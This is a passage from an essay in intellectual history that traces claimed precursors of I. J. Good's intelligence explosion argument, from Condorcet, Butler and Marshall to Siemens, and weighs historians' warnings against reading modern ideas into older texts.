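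| Earlier text | What it shares with Good | Evidence that Good knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet's *Sketch* (1795) | Progress that speeds itself up | None |
| Thornton's newspaper item (1847) | Machines that correct themselves and surpass us | None |
| Marshall's "Ye Machine" (about 1867) | Machines that learn, multiply and outdo us | None, and it was unpublished until 1994 |
| Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) | Machines that take control | A listing in a paper that Good cites |
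| Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879) | Machines that replace us | None |
| Turing's 1950 paper | A critical size above which ideas multiply | Good cites it and had worked with its author |

### Condorcet and the decibans

Nobody has shown a link from Condorcet to Good. Prasad, who argues for Condorcet's priority, calls the contributions of Good and the other twentieth-century writers "independent". Missing translations, which he blames for Condorcet's neglect, do not explain the lack of a known link, because the *Sketch* had been available in English since 1796.

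Probability is a more promising place to look for a connection than the history of progress. In the *Essay*, Condorcet calculated how far to trust a majority from its margin alone. If each voter is independently right with probability p, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that a majority with a margin of m votes is right are

(p / (1 − p))^m to 1

With p = 0.6 and a margin of 12, the odds are about 130 to 1 whether the vote was 12 to 0 or 56 to 44.

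At Bletchley, Turing's section used the same mathematics to weigh clues to the German naval cipher. Each independent clue multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by some factor, so the codebreakers added the logarithms of the factors, in units called decibans. A factor's value in decibans is ten times its base-10 logarithm, so one vote with p = 0.6 would be worth about 1.76 decibans, and a margin of 12 votes about 21. Good proposed rounding the scores to the nearest half deciban, which he thought cut the time needed by about half.

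The formulas match exactly, but this is not evidence that anyone at Bletchley had read Condorcet, because both follow from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Good told Banks that he once asked Turing whether the method was really Bayes' theorem, and Turing, who had not mentioned Bayes before, replied "I suppose so." Good had read John Maynard Keynes on probability, and Keynes discusses Condorcet, so Good may well have known Condorcet's name as a mathematician, but this would not have told him anything about the *Sketch*.

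### The case against looking for precursors

In his 1969 essay, Skinner objects not only to careless claims about influence but also to historians who start with a modern doctrine and search old books for approximations to it. These historians turn a few scattered remarks into a theory, then praise the author for foresight or blame him for not finishing it. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer whom historians credited with a view on the separation of powers, a doctrine developed only centuries later. Skinner's rule is that we cannot say a person meant something if that person could never have accepted it as a description of what he meant.

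By this rule Condorcet did not anticipate the intelligence explosion. He would have recognised the claim that science and teaching speed each other up, because he made it, but he had no concept of machines designing machines and so could not have agreed that he was describing a weak form of that process. Calling his account "incomplete" judges it against an aim he did not have.

The French philosopher of science Georges Canguilhem was harsher. In his *Études d'histoire et de philosophie des sciences* (1968), he defined a precursor as someone who supposedly travelled part of a road that another person later finished. He argued that historians must first check that the two stretches belong to the same road, and he took enthusiasm for precursors as a sign that they had not. Condorcet wanted to know whether human improvement must stop, while Good wanted to know how people could survive. Babbage,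 in the passage about the growth of knowledge, was advising a manufacturing country on its future.

Bullock applies the warning to his own chapter. He says earlier writers had treated Babbage's life as a step in steady progress towards the present. He worries that putting Babbage, Jevons and Marshall side by side will suggest an "artificially neat causal chain" towards modern AI. Machine intelligence was a life's work for one of his subjects and a brief interest for another, and some of his material comes from footnotes.

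The chapter also shows how hard this advice is to follow. Bullock writes that Marshall had imagined the first "evolutionary algorithm", a program that finds solutions by generating and testing variations. But nobody in Marshall's paper uses the machines to solve a problem. Marshall was remarking on how instincts might arise, and the modern term makes his remark sound like an invention.

These objections apply to claims about what people meant or caused, but we can still compare their arguments. If Marshall's machine can learn, reproduce and discover unknown laws, and no explosion follows from his description, then those abilities are not sufficient for one. An explosion must also require something else, such as the machine applying its knowledge to its own design. We can conclude this without supposing that Marshall was trying to state Good's argument. The comparison is fair only if we settle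 on the definition before looking at the old text, since a looser definition will always let more texts count as precedents.

When a reader, Wei Dai, doubted that the timeline was worth the time, Muehlhauser answered that it could reduce hero worship and help people estimate how often others reach such conclusions independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea he had not seen elsewhere, but he found none. The estimate is harder to make than the timeline suggests, because Turing knew both von Neumann and Good, so the three men's statements between 1949 and 1959 are not separate discoveries.

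Even several separate discoveries of the argument would be weak evidence that it is right. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent judgments, and agreement counts for much less when people share their premises. Butler, Marshall and Eliot had all been thinking about evolution, so a mistake in extending it to machines could have misled all of them.

### Acceleration as inherited prophecy

Another explanation for the resemblances is that the writers shared an older religious expectation. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck examined this expectation in an essay on the shortening of time, collected in *Zeitschichten* (2000). He began with a medieval prophecy, attributed to the Tiburtine Sibyl, that before the end of the world years will shrink to months, months to weeks, weeks to days and days to hours. The Gospel of Mark also says that God will shorten the days for the sake of the elect.

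Koselleck paired this with an 1886 lecture by the engineer and industrialist Werner von Siemens, who announced a law of constant acceleration in civilisation. Siemens said developments that had once taken centuries took decades at the beginning of his own period and now took only years. This is closer to runaway growth than anything in Turgot, Condorcet or Babbage, because the periods get shorter. If the first took a century and each later one took a tenth as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a little over 111 years. Siemens was giving his audience round figures and did not draw this conclusion.

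The Sibyl and Siemens describe almost the same sequence, but Koselleck stressed that they mean different things by it. In the prophecy God shortens time itself, whereas for Siemens people do more in a year of the same length. Koselleck thought that people in the early modern period transferred the old expectation that the end would approach faster onto their own achievements. By the nineteenth century, railways and the telegraph gave people direct experience of acceleration, so the idea no longer depended on the Bible.

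There is good evidence for the transfer, better than the evidence of transmission between most of the texts in the usual lineage. In the *Novum Organum*, Bacon quotes Daniel's prophecy that many would travel to and fro and knowledge would increase, and he concludes that voyages of discovery and the advance of the sciences were destined for the same age. Condorcet names Joseph Priestley, a clergyman as well as a chemist, among the first advocates of unlimited improvement. Priestley wrote in 1768 that the end of the world would be "glorious and paradisaical", and he found support for this in scripture.

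Yet the borrowing explains the mood of these arguments better than their reasoning. Karl Löwith had derived the idea of progress from Christian hope. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg replied in 1966 that the end of the world breaks into history from outside, whereas progress grows out of conditions already present. Turgot's account of mathematics and physics helping each other describes growth from existing conditions and owes nothing to prophecy, and the same is true of Good's argument. Religious expectation may explain the appeal of a fixed date, such as Henry Adams's 1921, but it does not settle whether machines could design better machines.

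### What the searches miss

Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, and Taylor soon had to add to their results in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*. The additions include John Adolphus Etzler, a German-born inventor who promised Americans a paradise of automatic machinery in 1833, and the Hungarian writer Frigyes Karinthy. In Karinthy's *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), Gulliver visits a world of intelligent machines that build one another. The novel did not appear in English until the 1960s.

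The problem also affects more recent periods. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem discussed machine intelligence at length in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a year before Good's paper, but according to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, a full English translation came out only in 2014. Records in English can also be inaccessible. Muehlhauser reports that members of the extropians' mailing list, where many ideas about AI began in the 1990s, had agreed to keep their early discussions private.

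Searching digitised texts for keywords creates a different bias, since it favours writers who happen to sound modern. A search for "thinking machine" will find Thornton's item of 1847 but not Turgot's comparison of genius to gold in a mine, which contains no word that a student of AI would look for. Quotation lists then repeat what one person found, often without the surrounding text, as happened to Thornton's item. Butler's letter reached a new audience in this way when Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy posted it on social media, according to Slashdot.

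Some precursors would also appear by chance. If 10,000 people published remarks about the future of machines in the nineteenth century, and one in a thousand happened to write something resembling Good's paragraph, a complete search would find ten precursors with no connection to one another or to Good. To judge whether ten is surprising, we would need to know how many writers wrote about the subject without saying anything similar, and no one collects those examples.

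### Why the argument came so late

Muehlhauser compares Good's argument to natural selection, which also seems obvious once stated. In his view, Good's argument needs little more than the beliefs that the mind is a physical mechanism and that science progresses. People who understood the mechanism could improve it, then use their improved minds to improve it again. Ancient Greek atomists already thought the mind was physical. Muehlhauser guesses that the argument came only with the computer because, until then, nobody could imagine intelligence running outside the human skull on a faster material.

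The Greeks lacked the second belief, since those who thought the world runs in cycles expected any progress to end in ruin. By the mid-eighteenth century, both beliefs were available in France. Julien Offray de La Mettrie published *Man a Machine* in 1747, and Turgot gave his discourse on progress three years later. Nobody there seems to have combined the two beliefs into Good's argument, so they were not enough to produce it.

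Muehlhauser's guess about the skull fits this case but not Marshall's, because Marshall had already imagined a mind in a machine and still did not have it design its successors. Darwin may be part of the reason. He had just explained how complicated bodies could improve without a designer, and Marshall and Eliot extended that explanation to machines. A machine that designed its successors would have put a designer back into the explanation.

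Another obstacle was Wilford Hall's belief that no machine can make something more complex than itself. In a 1948 lecture that Muehlhauser quotes, von Neumann limited this rule to automata below a certain minimum complexity. Anyone who accepted this no longer had a general reason to think each generation of machines must be worse than the last.

Computers made it easier to imagine machines improving their own design. In Marshall's day, a machine's design was in drawings and in the skill of workmen, which the machine couldn't access. A computer stores its instructions in the same form as its data, so one program can read and change another. Good noted in 1962 that people could now modify programs "in minutes rather than weeks", and he expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially as a result. He could therefore propose teaching a machine how it was built and having it design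 a better one, and expect the next round of improvement to be short.

Good told Banks that the progress of mathematics had made his childhood discovery easier for him than it was for the Greeks, because he knew about decimals, while they began with only whole numbers and fractions. He added that decimals had also distracted him. Computers may likewise have both helped and hindered the intelligence explosion argument, since they made the idea easier to state but were so plainly unintelligent in the 1950s that most scientists, by Good's account, denied that intelligent machines were feasible.

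Some people who worked with computers also missed the argument. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, who had helped sell some of the first British computers, said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good took this as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the cost.
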